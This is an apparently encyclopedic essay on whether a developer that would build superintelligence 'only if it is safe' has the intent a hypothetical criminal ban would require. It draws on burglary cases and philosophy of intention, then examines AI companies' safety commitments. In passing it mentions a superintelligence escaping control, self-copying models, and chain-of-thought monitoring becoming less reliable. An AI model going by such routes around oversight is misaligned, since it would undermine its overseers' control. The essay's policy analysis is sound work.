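# Conditional intent and developers who would build superintelligence only if it proved safe

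## The question: does "only if it is safe" count as intending to build superintelligence?

In criminal law, conditional intent is an intention to do something if, or only if, some condition holds. Courts have dealt with it in cases about burglars, would-be thieves and carjackers. The same issue would come up in artificial intelligence (AI) if a country made it a crime to work towards superintelligence, an AI system that outperforms humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. Suppose a statute punishes anyone who trains AI models with the purpose of building superintelligence. A company trains ever stronger models, and its executives say they hope to build superintelligence, but only once researchers have solved alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers and users intend. If nobody solves it, they say, they will never take the last step. The company certainly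 trains models, but it is much harder to say whether it does so with the purpose the statute forbids.

Lawmakers in Britain and the United States proposed bans on developing superintelligence in September 2026. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill that the non-profit ControlAI had drafted, as the law firm Pinsent Masons reported in *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* (2026). Two weeks later, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the American bill. Neither looks likely to pass soon. The British government will not back Sobel's bill, according to Figueiredo's *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), and the American one faces long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress, as Fortune reported in *'It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026).

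No court appears to have decided a case like the company's, so any answer has to come by analogy from other crimes. The legal scholar Kenneth Campbell gave some support for such analogies in *Conditional intention* (1982), where he observed that the problem had arisen mainly in theft and related offences but could arise wherever a crime requires intention.

### Conduct and mental element

A crime generally requires both a forbidden act and a "mental element", or mens rea, that makes the act deserve punishment, as Foster (2021) explains in *Mens Rea*, an overview for the US Congress. A person who only daydreams about superintelligence commits no offence, because there is no act. Under the imagined statute, the act is training AI models, which thousands of people do every day for ordinary reasons. The same training run could be a step towards a better coding assistant or towards superintelligence,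 so whether it is a crime depends almost entirely on the mental element.

Legislatures can create offences for which the defendant's state of mind is irrelevant. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Mental States in Criminal Law*, these "strict liability" offences are a limited class, and many of them involve explosives or toxic substances. If a legislature banned superintelligence in this way, a company that built it could not defend itself by saying that it had intended to do so only if it was safe, though this might help it get a lighter sentence. Whether "only if it is safe" counts as intent therefore matters only where the prosecution has to prove something about what the company wanted, knew or foresaw.

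American lawyers usually classify those states of mind using terms from the *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 and many US states have drawn on. A person acts *purposely* as to a result when it is "his conscious object" to cause it. He acts *knowingly* when he is aware that his conduct is practically certain to cause it, whether or not he wants it. He acts *recklessly* when he "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" of it and doing so grossly departs from how a law-abiding person would behave.

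In *Borden v. United States* (2021), reproduced by FindLaw, two US Supreme Court justices used drivers to illustrate purpose, knowledge and recklessness. Justice Elena Kagan's example of purpose was a driver who steers straight at a neighbour he hates, wanting to hit him. Her example of knowledge was a getaway driver who sees a pedestrian in his path and keeps going, certain that he will run the man over, although he would have preferred a clear road. In dissent, Justice Brett Kavanaugh gave an example of recklessness, in which a man drives at 80 miles per hour through a neighbourhood and hits a child, though he neither meant to nor was certain he would.

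The same three positions exist for AI developers. One company trains a model to build superintelligence. Another wants only a product to sell, but is practically certain that its next training run will produce superintelligence. A third neither wants nor expects superintelligence, but sees a serious chance of it and goes ahead without good reason. "Only if it is safe" is a reply to the accusation against the first company, because it concerns the company's aim. It is a much weaker defense for the other two. If a company cannot tell in advance whether a training run will produce superintelligence, promising to build it only under good conditions does not give the company control over the outcome.

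Whether a developer is reckless also depends on which risk it disregards. A developer might take great care to ensure that any superintelligence it builds will be harmless, yet be careless about whether it builds one. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, the draft behind Sobel's proposal, covers people who recklessly disregard the risk of developing superintelligence at all, as well as those who intentionally engage in activities "designed to develop" it.

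The meaning of "intent" also varies. In the *Model Penal Code*, "with intent" means purposely, so Kagan's getaway driver would not intend to hit the pedestrian. English lawyers often use "intention" more broadly, to include results that a person foresees as virtually certain. The difference hardly matters for a company that openly hopes to build superintelligence one day, though it could matter a good deal for one that expects to build it but would rather not.

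### Crimes that look ahead

Some offences require an intention to do something that the defendant has not yet done and may never do. Lawyers call this an ulterior intent, and burglary is the standard example. Under section 9 of England's *Theft Act 1968*, a person commits burglary by entering a building as a trespasser with intent to steal. A man who climbs through a window to take some jewellery and meets a police officer in the hallway is already a burglar, although he has touched nothing. The same section separately covers a trespasser who goes on to steal or tries to. The man in the hallway has done neither, so the prosecution can rely only on his entry and what he intended.

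Many crimes are defined partly by what the person intends to do next. In *Conditional Intent and Mens Rea* (2004), the philosopher Gideon Yaffe lists assault with intent to kill and possession of drugs with intent to distribute them, each a much graver crime than plain assault or plain possession. He also includes every crime of attempt, since nobody can attempt murder without intending to commit it. Attempt matters for the American bill because Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposes penalties for anyone who "attempts to violate" the prohibition. An offence in Britain's Terrorism Act 2006 is even closer to the imagined statute. Under that Act, any conduct can be criminal if a person engages in it to prepare for an act of terrorism that he intends.

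The imagined ban on superintelligence has the same structure, since the company trains its models now and any superintelligence would come later. Legislators have an obvious reason to write the offence this way. If no one could be guilty until a superintelligence existed, prosecution might come too late to do any good.

Conditional intentions cause trouble mostly in crimes of this kind. In *Beyond the Present-Fault Paradigm*, Child and Hunt (2021) explain why by distinguishing the time when the defendant acts from the later time when he plans to do something further. Suppose a man resolves to kill his debtor if the debtor does not pay. His intention is conditional while he waits, but not once he kills the debtor, because the killing shows that the condition came true or that he dropped it. A court trying him for murder therefore doesn't need a theory of conditional intent. Now suppose he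 is instead on trial for something he did while waiting, such as buying a gun with intent to kill. Whether the deadline is still to come or the debtor paid the next morning, the man's intention was conditional when he bought the gun, and the court has to decide whether it counts as intent to kill.

The company is in the same position as the man who has bought the gun. Suppose prosecutors charge it in 2029 over a training run in 2028, and by then nobody has solved alignment and the company has not built superintelligence. It has not yet had to decide whether to build it, and perhaps never will, so the jurors have to judge what it intended in 2028 from its statements, internal documents and spending. If the company had gone on to build superintelligence, its earlier promise would be of little use in deciding whether it had meant to, because it would have built it on purpose, either thinking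 the condition was met or no longer caring.

John Child argues in *Understanding Ulterior Mens Rea* (2017) that an intention about one's own future conduct is always conditional. Sometimes the condition is stated, as when a woman means to rob a shop only if she cannot pay her rent. But even a robber who has made no exceptions in his plan would turn back if he found police surrounding the shop. If Child is right, as he seems to be on this point, the company cannot show that it lacks the intention to build superintelligence just by pointing to a condition, and has to explain why the safety condition is different from others.

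### Two simple answers

On one view, a developer that plans to build superintelligence only if it is safe still intends to build it. The company has chosen the goal, hired people and spent money to reach it, and left open only whether to take the final step. A burglar who would steal only if the house turned out to be empty has the intention that burglary requires, and it is hard to see why a developer should be treated differently. The US Supreme Court reasoned in broadly this way in *Holloway v. United States* (1999), which concerned a carjacker who was ready to harm drivers only if they resisted.

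There is a lot to be said for this view. In the 1970s, English judges briefly tried the alternative and were reluctant to find that people intended to steal if they would have stolen only property worth taking. Child and Hunt recount that this approach made the offences in question close to useless, and the courts abandoned it. Any defendant can point to some condition in his plans. The developer's condition also doesn't change the work that comes before the final step. Until the final decision, a company that will build superintelligence only if it is safe may buy the same chips and make the same discoveries as one that will build it regardless. Legislators who banned the work because they feared where it leads may have wanted to stop both companies.

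This view wrongly treats every condition alike. A woman finds an umbrella in a restaurant and takes it home, intending to keep it only if the owner says he no longer wants it. Her plan to keep it is conditional, as the burglar's plan is. But it would be bizarre to call her a thief, because her condition protects the owner, whom the law of theft is meant to protect, while the burglar's condition protects only the burglar.

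The opposite view is that a developer who refuses to build anything dangerous does not have the aim that the law condemns. The developer wants a safe superintelligence and has resolved not to build a dangerous one. The safety condition is more than a good motive, because it limits what the developer is willing to do. A robber who needs the money for rent still intends to rob, and a developer who wants superintelligence in order to cure diseases still intends to build it. Anyone who thinks people should answer for what they set out to bring about has to give the safety condition some weight.

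But this view assumes that the law condemns only *dangerous* superintelligence. A legislature could have forbidden all superintelligence, perhaps because it did not trust anyone to tell which kinds are safe. In that case, a company that wants a safe superintelligence still wants something the law forbids. The developer also differs from the woman with the umbrella, who leaves the decision to the owner, who knows what he wants. The developer may be deciding for itself whether the superintelligence is safe, and it could be wrong.

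Both answers have a home in a single sentence of the *Model Penal Code*. Where an offence requires a particular purpose, section 2.02(6) makes a conditional purpose sufficient, unless the condition "negatives the harm or evil" that legislators wrote the offence to prevent. The part before "unless" deals with the burglar and the part after it with the umbrella. So the company will hardly get anywhere by insisting that its purpose is conditional, and the prosecutor cannot win merely by replying that conditional purposes count. They have to argue about what harm the ban is meant to prevent, and whether the company's condition really would prevent it. That depends on several questions:

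1. What do the developer's executives mean by "only if"? They may have decided to build superintelligence once it is safe, or they may have decided nothing yet beyond a refusal to build it while it is dangerous.
2. Does the law require purpose, or is recklessness enough?
3. Is the harm that legislators wanted to prevent the arrival of an *unsafe* superintelligence, the arrival of any superintelligence, or also the risks of the work that leads up to it?
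4. If the developer kept to its condition, would that harm really not occur?
5. Does it matter that the developer cannot know whether the condition holds until it has done much of the work and examined the result?
6. Who decides that the system is safe, and how often would they be wrong?

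## What a conditional intention is, and the different things "only if" can mean

An executive who says "we will build superintelligence only if it is safe" has, read literally, ruled out building an unsafe one but not committed to building a safe one. Similarly, a man who drinks only at weddings may not drink at every wedding. But most listeners would take her to mean both things, and they are probably right if her company is training ever stronger models. She then has two intentions: to build superintelligence if it is safe, and not to build it if it isn't. A prosecutor would rely on the first intention and the company on the second.

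A person who has one plan if a condition is met and another if it isn't cannot always keep to both. The philosopher Luca Ferrero illustrates this in *Conditional Intentions* (2009) with characters from Mozart's opera *Don Giovanni*. Donna Anna intends to go to a party if Don Ottavio is going, and to stay at home if he is not. If the party is about to start and she still doesn't know what he is doing, she has to give up one of her plans and take a chance. A developer would be in the same position if its safety tests were inconclusive and a rival were close to superintelligence. The wording of its condition would then matter, because a company that has resolved to build only if superintelligence *is* safe does not know what to do when it cannot tell, whereas one that has resolved to build only once somebody has *shown* it to be safe knows that it must not build yet.

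### An intention with a condition inside it

On Ferrero's account, the condition in a conditional intention is part of what the person intends, and it determines what would count as carrying the intention out. Ferrero holds that the person has this intention even before the condition comes true. The person has already made up their mind, and to be rational they must get ready to act in case the condition comes true and avoid other plans that would make acting impossible. A company that intends to build superintelligence if it is safe, and would need its data centres to do so, would be irrational to sell them.

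The condition doesn't weaken the person's resolve, either. A woman who will leave her job if her employer moves abroad can be as determined as a colleague who is leaving anyway. She has committed herself to leaving in fewer circumstances, and Ferrero thinks a conditional intention is a lesser commitment only in this sense.

If the condition of a conditional intention fails, Ferrero argues, the intention becomes moot and the person has to think again about what to do. Elementary logic might suggest instead that she has carried it out, because "if A, then B" counts as true whenever A is false. On that reading, a nurse who intends to change a patient's dressing tomorrow if he is still alive could carry out her intention by killing him. Ferrero thinks a defender of the reading could blame the oddity of this result on the nurse's professional duties. His main objection is that carrying out an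 intention is an achievement, and a person achieves nothing just because a condition has failed. If somebody proved tomorrow that no superintelligence could ever be safe, the company's intention to build one would become moot. But the company would still have had the intention last year, when it was training its models.

Ferrero also separates conditions that restrict an intention from conditions that merely make the action possible. In *Don Giovanni*, the abandoned Donna Elvira sings that if she finds Don Giovanni, and he does not return to her, she will tear out his heart. She has to find him to kill him, so "if I find him" does not restrict her intention. "If he does not return to me" does, because it rules out a killing that she could otherwise carry out. Similarly, a developer who says "if we can raise the money" is naming something needed to build the system. "If it is safe" normally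 restricts the plan, since a company might well be able to build a superintelligence that was not safe.

### Forecasts, open questions, options, hopes and bluffs

A person can use the words of a conditional intention without having one. Ferrero's example is "If Don Giovanni invites the statue to dinner, the statue will dine with him." This may describe a plan the statue already has, or it may be a forecast that the statue will form one once invited. Similarly, an executive who says "if alignment is solved, we will build superintelligence" may be announcing a decision, or she may be predicting what a future board will do, perhaps against her advice. If she is only making a prediction, she does not yet intend anything.

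She may also be undecided. Ferrero imagines Donna Anna thinking, "If Don Giovanni killed my father, I'll kill Don Giovanni," and then choosing to sleep on it. Everything she has considered so far favors revenge, but she hasn't decided to take it. Similarly, a company's board could have ruled out building an unsafe superintelligence but still be arguing about whether the world should have a safe one. In *Understanding Ulterior Mens Rea*, Child accepts that a person who intends to do something may still toy with alternatives, but he takes serious consideration of them as a sign that the person hasn't decided and so has no intention. This could help a developer whose board minutes record a real argument about whether to build superintelligence, but not one whose board has discussed only how to build it first.

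Conditions that depend on a person's own future attitude can hide indecision. Child and Hunt mention the worry that someone who sets such a condition has put off the decision and committed herself to nothing. "We will build it if we still think that is wise" leaves open almost everything that a plan would settle. "If it is safe" is better, because safety is a fact about the system. But if the company alone will judge what is safe enough and has no standard in mind, the two conditions may differ little.

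Keeping an option open is harder to classify, because it involves real preparation. McCarthy (2016), in *Ethical Sex*, discusses an example from the legal philosopher John Finnis. A man resolves on his wedding day to be faithful, but keeps his address book of former girlfriends in case marriage disappoints him. Finnis says the man has not chosen adultery, even conditionally, but has only refused to rule it out. Finnis nevertheless calls him an adulterer "in his heart". McCarthy thinks this needs more argument. He compares the husband to a partly reformed alcoholic who keeps an unopened bottle of whiskey on the sideboard for years because he isn't sure how he will feel later. Both men firmly intend to keep something they have not yet decided to use.

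McCarthy seems right that keeping the address book is different from planning an affair. A company could be in a similar position if it built enormous data centres so that a future board could choose to build superintelligence, but had not decided what that board should do. Under a statute that requires the purpose of building superintelligence, it would have a better defence than a company that had decided to build a safe superintelligence. But it might have trouble proving that it was undecided, because a data centre looks the same either way.

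In the imagined case, the company's executives say they "hope" to build superintelligence. Hoping for something doesn't commit a person to doing anything about it, and someone can hope for a safe superintelligence while wanting somebody else to build it. People also say "hope" when they have a firm plan but doubt it will succeed, as when an athlete in training says she hopes to run in the Olympics. The way to tell which someone means is to look at what they do.

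An executive may also be bluffing, and it matters which part of her statement is false. If she talks about superintelligence to impress investors, and her company has no plan to build it, the company lacks the forbidden purpose, though it may have defrauded the investors. If she talks about safety to calm the public, and the company would build superintelligence whatever the tests showed, its intention has no safety condition and the rest of this discussion does not apply to it. Child holds that a state of mind must be "settled and genuine" to count in law, and a court would have to apply this test to both the company's plan to build and its refusal to build.

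### Conditions in the plan and other reasons for stopping

Even a sincere person would give up her plan in some circumstances that play no part in it. In *Mens Rea and Inchoate Crimes* (1997), the legal scholars Larry Alexander and Kimberly Kessler distinguish these circumstances from conditions inside the plan. A burglar who means to steal only if the house is empty, and has watched it for a week to learn when the owners go out, has made that condition part of his plan. He would also run away if the roof caught fire, but he has never thought about fire, and the possibility has not affected anything he has done.

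Almost any developer would stop if it learned for certain that its next model would kill everyone, including its own staff. That willingness is not enough to count as a safety condition, because then almost every developer would have one and the term would not distinguish between them. A company whose plan includes a safety condition will act differently before anyone knows whether the system is safe. It might decide in advance what evidence would satisfy it, give someone the power to halt a training run, and refuse contracts that promise a superintelligence by a certain date. A company that has done none of this and will go ahead unless disaster becomes obvious is more like the burglar in the fire example.

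Alexander and Kessler also describe someone who means to kill X only if X is not a police officer. If he is charged with an offence that requires an intent to kill a police officer, his condition matters. He is prepared to kill, and other charges may fit him. But one element of this offence, which the prosecution must prove, is that the victim is a police officer, and he means to kill only if that element is absent. If he keeps to his plan, he will never kill a police officer. By contrast, a man who means to kill a police officer only if the officer is alone will do exactly what the offence describes when his condition is met.

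For a developer, the equivalent of "only if X is not a police officer" is "only if it is not superintelligent". A company might try to build the most capable system it could while stopping short of superintelligence, and if it meant this, its purpose would exclude what the statute forbids. "Only if it is safe" has the same effect under a statute that forbids *unsafe* superintelligence. If the statute forbids all superintelligence, it still covers a safe one, and the developer is closer to the man waiting for the officer to be alone. The developer could still argue that its condition prevents the harm the legislators had in mind, but that argument concerns the law's purpose, not whether an element is missing.

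### Does every intention have an "if" in it?

Child claims that an intention about one's own future conduct is always conditional, even that of a robber who has never thought about the police. This makes it hard to distinguish plans from other reasons for stopping. Child has some support from other writers on intention. The legal scholar Gregory Klass observes that when he says he intends to go to a meeting, it would be silly to take him to mean that he will go no matter what, since he does not intend to go if it is cancelled. Ferrero likewise argues that intentions have a "deep structure" of conditions, most of which people never mention and many of which they have not thought about. Someone who plans a holiday would give it up after an earthquake or a death in the family, and could say so at once if asked.

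The philosopher Donald Davidson thought that most intentions are not conditional, though he accepted that some are, such as an intention to leave a party early if the music is too loud. A man who intends to eat a hearty breakfast tomorrow will not eat it if he wakes up without an appetite, but Davidson would not describe him as intending to eat breakfast *if he is hungry*. The man has formed an unconditional intention because he expects to be hungry. In a line that Child quotes, Davidson wrote that such an intention "is not conditional in form", and that its existence depends on the person's beliefs. Otherwise the intention would have to include every condition that might make the man change his mind, and nobody could list them all.

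Ferrero accepts that nobody could list every condition on an intention, but says that an unmentioned condition still belongs to the intention if it would shape what the person thinks and does when something brings it up. This works well for earthquakes, but less well for a robber who finds that the shopkeeper is his cousin and goes home. He might say that he had always meant to rob only strangers, or that he had meant to rob this shop and changed his mind, and his conduct may not show which is true. People plainly do change their minds when they learn something new, but we could no longer say so if we counted every fact that would have stopped him as a condition of his original plan.

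So Child's claim is probably too strong. Writing later with Hunt, he said more cautiously that intentions about future acts "arguably" always have conditions. But his legal argument does not depend on the word "always". The robber intends to rob whether we say that he intends to rob unless the police are there, or that he intends to rob and expects no police. Child and Hunt propose that a person intends a future act when she "commits to doing so under certain conditions". On this test, a condition neither creates nor removes an intention. The court asks what she has committed to doing and in which circumstances.

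The disagreement with Davidson matters for one thing that developers might say. Imagine an executive who announces, "We are building superintelligence because we are confident that we can make it safe." Safety is her reason for the plan, not a condition in it. If she loses her confidence, she will have to think again, perhaps with a rival catching up and investors waiting, and she may find another reason to continue. An executive who intends to build superintelligence only if it is safe has already decided what to do in that situation. Philosophers still dispute how closely conditions and reasons are connected. Ferrero, in *Ludwig on Conditional Actions*, objects to Kirk Ludwig's account, which explains conditional intentions through the person's reasons for action, and prefers a purely formal definition. Ludwig, in *Reply to Ferrero*, defends his account, but he too argues against treating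 a person's reasons for an intention as part of what she intends. If he is right, the intention of the executive who says "because" includes no safety condition, even if she is sincere.

An example from Child suggests that a person can intend to do something even if the condition for doing it is unlikely to be met. If a man resolved to kill someone if he won the lottery twice, then did both, nobody would treat the long odds as a reason for leniency. The example counts against any developers who feel that they hardly intend to build superintelligence because they think a convincing demonstration of safety is improbable. It is weaker if the police arrest the man before he has won anything, and Child suggests that prosecutors might use their discretion in such cases. Ferrero notes that a person who thinks a condition remote, and the action unimportant, can reasonably do no more than keep the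 possibility alive. A company that spends billions on preparing for superintelligence is therefore hard to believe when it calls its condition remote, unless it would have spent the money anyway on products it could sell sooner.

### Four places to put a safety condition

Developers who say they care about safety can make different things conditional on it. The four statements below sound alike but describe different intentions about building superintelligence.

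- "We will not start training a superintelligence until researchers know how to make it safe."
- "We will train stronger and stronger models, and stop if the tests look bad."
- "We will not release a superintelligence until we have shown that it is safe."
- "We are building a safe superintelligence."

A company that puts the condition on *starting* has the clearest claim to restraint. It does no training of the forbidden kind until researchers know how to make superintelligence safe, though it may buy chips and design the system before then. Under the imagined statute, its position depends on why it trains today's models. If it trains them only to sell them, it is not yet doing anything for the sake of superintelligence. If it trains them partly to learn how to build superintelligence, it is already taking steps towards something it conditionally intends, and the condition covers less of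 its work than it seemed to.

If the condition is on *continuing*, the company has already begun. It is training models now in order to reach superintelligence, and it plans to stop if the work proves unsafe. This resembles the burglar who is already in the house and will leave if he hears someone upstairs. The developer's reason for stopping is much more creditable, which may matter a great deal when a court asks what harm the law is meant to prevent, but it doesn't affect whether the company intends to build superintelligence.

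A condition on *release* is not a condition on building. Suppose a man distils whisky without a licence and will sell it only if a laboratory finds it fit to drink. The test may protect his customers, but his intention to distil whisky is unconditional. Similarly, a company that will build superintelligence, test it and then decide whether anyone outside may use it has an unconditional intention to build superintelligence. The condition may matter if a statute forbids only the sale or deployment of superintelligence, but if the statute forbids development, the condition applies only to a step that comes after the crime.

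The fourth statement, about building a *safe superintelligence*, contains no "if". The word "safe" describes what the company is trying to make. A man who intends to steal a diamond necklace intends to steal a necklace, and wanting a particular kind does not make his intention conditional. Likewise, a company that aims at a safe superintelligence aims at a superintelligence, and its intention may be unconditional even though its object is narrower.

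Adding an "if" may not change this. Suppose the company says, "We will build a safe superintelligence if alignment can be solved." The company then has to solve alignment, or have someone else solve it, before it can build what it wants, so the clause resembles Elvira's "if I find him". According to Ferrero, Davidson thought that such clauses only warn the listener that the speaker may fail, and do not express real conditions. Ferrero thinks Davidson went too far, because people have to keep track of what their plans require, but he agrees that these clauses do not restrict what a person intends. The company intends to build a safe superintelligence and is warning us that it may fail.

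The narrower aim has some merit. On Ferrero's account, a person who intends to act if a condition holds has no duty, from that intention alone, to help bring the condition about. A company with such an intention could wait forever for somebody else to solve alignment. But a company that aims at *safe* superintelligence fails by its own standard if the result is dangerous, so it has to work on safety as well as power. The aim still doesn't commit the company to anything if the safety work goes badly. A man who aims at a target may fire even though there are people behind it whom he doesn't intend to hit. To learn whether a developer would do the same, we have to ask whether it also intends not to build superintelligence if it cannot make it safe, which "only if" expresses but the aim of "safe superintelligence" leaves open.

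### Threats that are meant never to be carried out

A government that relies on nuclear deterrence also has a conditional plan. It will launch its missiles if another country attacks, and it says so in the hope that no country will. Ferrero follows the philosopher Michael Bratman in calling this a precautionary plan. In the opera, Masetto intends to beat Don Giovanni if he tries to seduce Masetto's fiancée, but would much rather he didn't try. Masetto can consistently prepare for the beating while doing his best to prevent the seduction. If he prevents it, he makes his plan to beat Don Giovanni pointless without having carried it out.

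Finnis thinks that a person who makes such a threat can sincerely intend to carry it out, though this isn't obvious. He holds that even a landowner who protects his property with a deadly device and posts clear warnings "conditionally, but really" intends to kill or seriously injure. The article *Of Peacocks, Tulips, and Shotguns* uses Finnis's own theory of intention to argue that he is wrong about the landowner. The landowner is in one way an easier case than the government, because his device will go off without any further decision from him, while the government will have to choose again on the day of the attack. Still, if the government is not bluffing and has settled on retaliation, Ferrero's account implies that it has a conditional intention to retaliate, however much it hopes never to act on it.

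A government that threatens nuclear retaliation hopes that the condition for launching is never met, but a developer that would build superintelligence only if it proved safe usually hopes that its condition will be met. It pays alignment researchers to make that happen, and it will build if they succeed. Anyone who thinks that the government really intends to launch should therefore find it easier to accept that the developer really intends to build. And anyone who excuses the government because it hopes the occasion never arises, a consideration to which Justice Antonin Scalia gave great weight in his dissent in *Holloway*, cannot excuse the developer on the same ground. The comparison with deterrence would better fit a company that would build superintelligence only if a hostile government were about to do so, and that was trying hard to keep that situation from arising.

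Working to make the condition true does not prove an intention to build. An academic may study alignment because she expects other people to build superintelligence whatever she does, and she might be glad if they all gave up. The developer differs from her because it is also preparing to build. If a company did only alignment research and trained no stronger models, it would be hard to tell apart from the academic, and a prosecutor would need other evidence that it intended to build superintelligence.

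## What developers have said about building only if it is safe

OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Safe Superintelligence have all published statements about making advanced AI safe, but none has promised quite what the imagined company's executives promise. Microsoft and Safe Superintelligence say they want to build a safe superintelligence, which leaves open what they would do if they could not make it safe. OpenAI says it will hold back "as needed". Anthropic had the clearest safety condition, a promise to stop training stronger models if its safeguards fell behind. It dropped the unconditional form of that promise in February 2026, arguing that one company pausing alone could leave the world less safe.

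### Safe superintelligence as a goal

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. Its founding statement, still on its website in August 2025, announced "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". A prosecutor under the imagined statute would need little more evidence of what the company wants. A company that sells chatbots can say it trains today's models for its customers, but Safe Superintelligence counts its freedom from "product cycles" as a strength.

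This goal states no condition, but the company comes closer to one when it says that it will advance capabilities as fast as possible while making sure its safety "always remains ahead". Read strictly, "always" is a condition on continuing, because work on capabilities must wait whenever safety falls behind. But it's hard to say what would count as falling behind, because nobody has a common measure of capability and safety. The company names no test and no outside judge, so presumably its own leaders would decide whether safety is still ahead.

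Microsoft announced a superintelligence team in November 2025 under Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) uses "superintelligence" for AI that goes far beyond human performance, so he seems to mean roughly what a ban would cover. Elsewhere on the company's website, he describes his own variety, "humanist superintelligence", as AI "designed to remain controllable, aligned, and firmly in service to humanity". This definition describes the designers' aim, and a superintelligence could escape control despite that aim, just as bridges sometimes collapse despite being designed to stand.

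Suleyman also told the news site Semafor that it would be "a crazy suicide mission" to "accelerate at all costs". Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, reported that the company would put human control ahead of maximum capability. Under that priority, Microsoft would choose a more controllable system over a stronger one, but it is unclear what the company would do if it could not control any superintelligence.

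### What OpenAI has promised

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defined artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI aimed to build, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI feared that developers might race to AGI without time for precautions, so it promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. The promise is easy to mistake for a safety condition, but it did not commit OpenAI to build AGI only if it proved safe.

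The promise in OpenAI's Charter might have slowed a race, but it would not have stopped anyone from building AGI, because OpenAI would have dropped its own effort to join the leading project. The promise also did not apply if that project was careless, so OpenAI would then have been free to keep racing.

It is unclear whether OpenAI still holds to its Charter's promise to step aside. OpenAI's chief executive did not repeat the promise when he set out the company's principles in April 2026, and Euronews (2026) took this to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. But the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, found that the company removed the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured as a for-profit business. That may reveal something about its priorities, but the word never specified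 when OpenAI should stop.

OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) comes closer to the imagined company's promise. The company called it obvious that nobody should "deploy" a superintelligence before they can "robustly align and control" it. This standard is demanding because it requires both alignment and control, and OpenAI can hardly exempt itself from a rule it announced for everybody. But the rule restricts deploying a superintelligence, not building one. AI companies sometimes use "deploy" for putting a model to work inside the company, as Anthropic does when it writes of "internally deployed" models. If OpenAI meant this too, the rule would apply sooner, before the company let a superintelligence help with its research, but the superintelligence would already exist.

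In *Our principles*, published in April 2026, Altman (2026) expects "periods" in which OpenAI will need to work with governments and other developers to ensure that they have "sufficiently solved" serious alignment and safety problems "before proceeding further". As worded, this is mostly a forecast. Altman does not say what would show that such a period had begun, or what OpenAI would do if the others refused to cooperate.

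OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further five months later, writing in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". "Scaling" here means training AI with more and more computing power, so the promise covers building as well as release. "Unilaterally" suggests that OpenAI would hold back even if its rivals did not. But "as needed" weakens the promise, because Pachocki says that confidence in safety has to limit scaling, and for now that confidence is OpenAI's own. He seems to see the difficulty, since he wants governments or other outside bodies to turn voluntary policies, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, into mandatory standards for continued development.

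Pachocki also gives reasons to doubt that the condition holds now. He reports that OpenAI's main method of checking its models, reading the reasoning they write out before answering, is becoming less reliable. He believes no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He recommends slowing down as needed while researchers improve both, whereas someone who would build only what had been shown to be safe might stop. Meanwhile, OpenAI directs its research towards AI that improves itself, because he thinks this is the only way to stay at the frontier.

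Pachocki thinks the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is that people will need them to defend against other dangerous AI. This argument is in tension with his promise to hold back, because the more dangerous the rest of the industry looks, the more reason OpenAI has to continue, even if it is unsure of its own models. He does warn that the need for defence must not become an excuse for recklessness.

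### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, setting out levels of AI capability and the safeguards each level would need. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The original wording, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, was that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outran the company's safety procedures. The main promise did not depend on what rivals did.

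For more than two years Anthropic kept that promise in the text while changing how it would decide whether the promise applied. In October 2024 it replaced tests specified in advance with a general requirement to make the case that a model was still far from a dangerous threshold, and it allowed six months between full assessments instead of three. If a model became able to copy itself and survive without human help, Anthropic would do more testing but would no longer automatically apply stricter safeguards. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to have the tests for each new safety level ready in advance, and in May it excluded theft by sophisticated insiders from one of its security standards.

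Anthropic had sensible reasons for some of this. Its best tests were changing too often for advance board approval to make much sense, and the three-month schedule had pushed staff to prioritize frequent tests over good ones. But each change gave the company more discretion. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still contained the core condition, describing the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep risks "below acceptable levels".

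Anthropic rewrote the condition in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which Anthropic (2026) still listed as the latest version on 2 December, separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever happens from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The demand for a strong argument that AI systems will not cause a catastrophe is now mainly a recommendation to the industry, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following the recommendations on its own.

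Anthropic still promises that if it has a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This duty lasts only as long as Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it comes with a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due to automated research.

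If competitors have such models too, and Anthropic has strong evidence that all of them can make strong arguments for safety, it must match or exceed their precautions, as far as it can judge them, and delay until it can. Neither commitment applies if a careless rival is close behind, or if Anthropic cannot tell how careful its rivals are. In those cases it says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing. So the policy does not settle what Anthropic would do if its own tests were inconclusive and a competitor were about to overtake it, which is when a safety condition is hardest to keep.

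Under OpenAI's Charter, if a careful rival came close to building AGI, that was a reason for OpenAI to give up its own attempt. Anthropic's policy works almost the opposite way, since a rival coming close can release Anthropic from its duty to delay.

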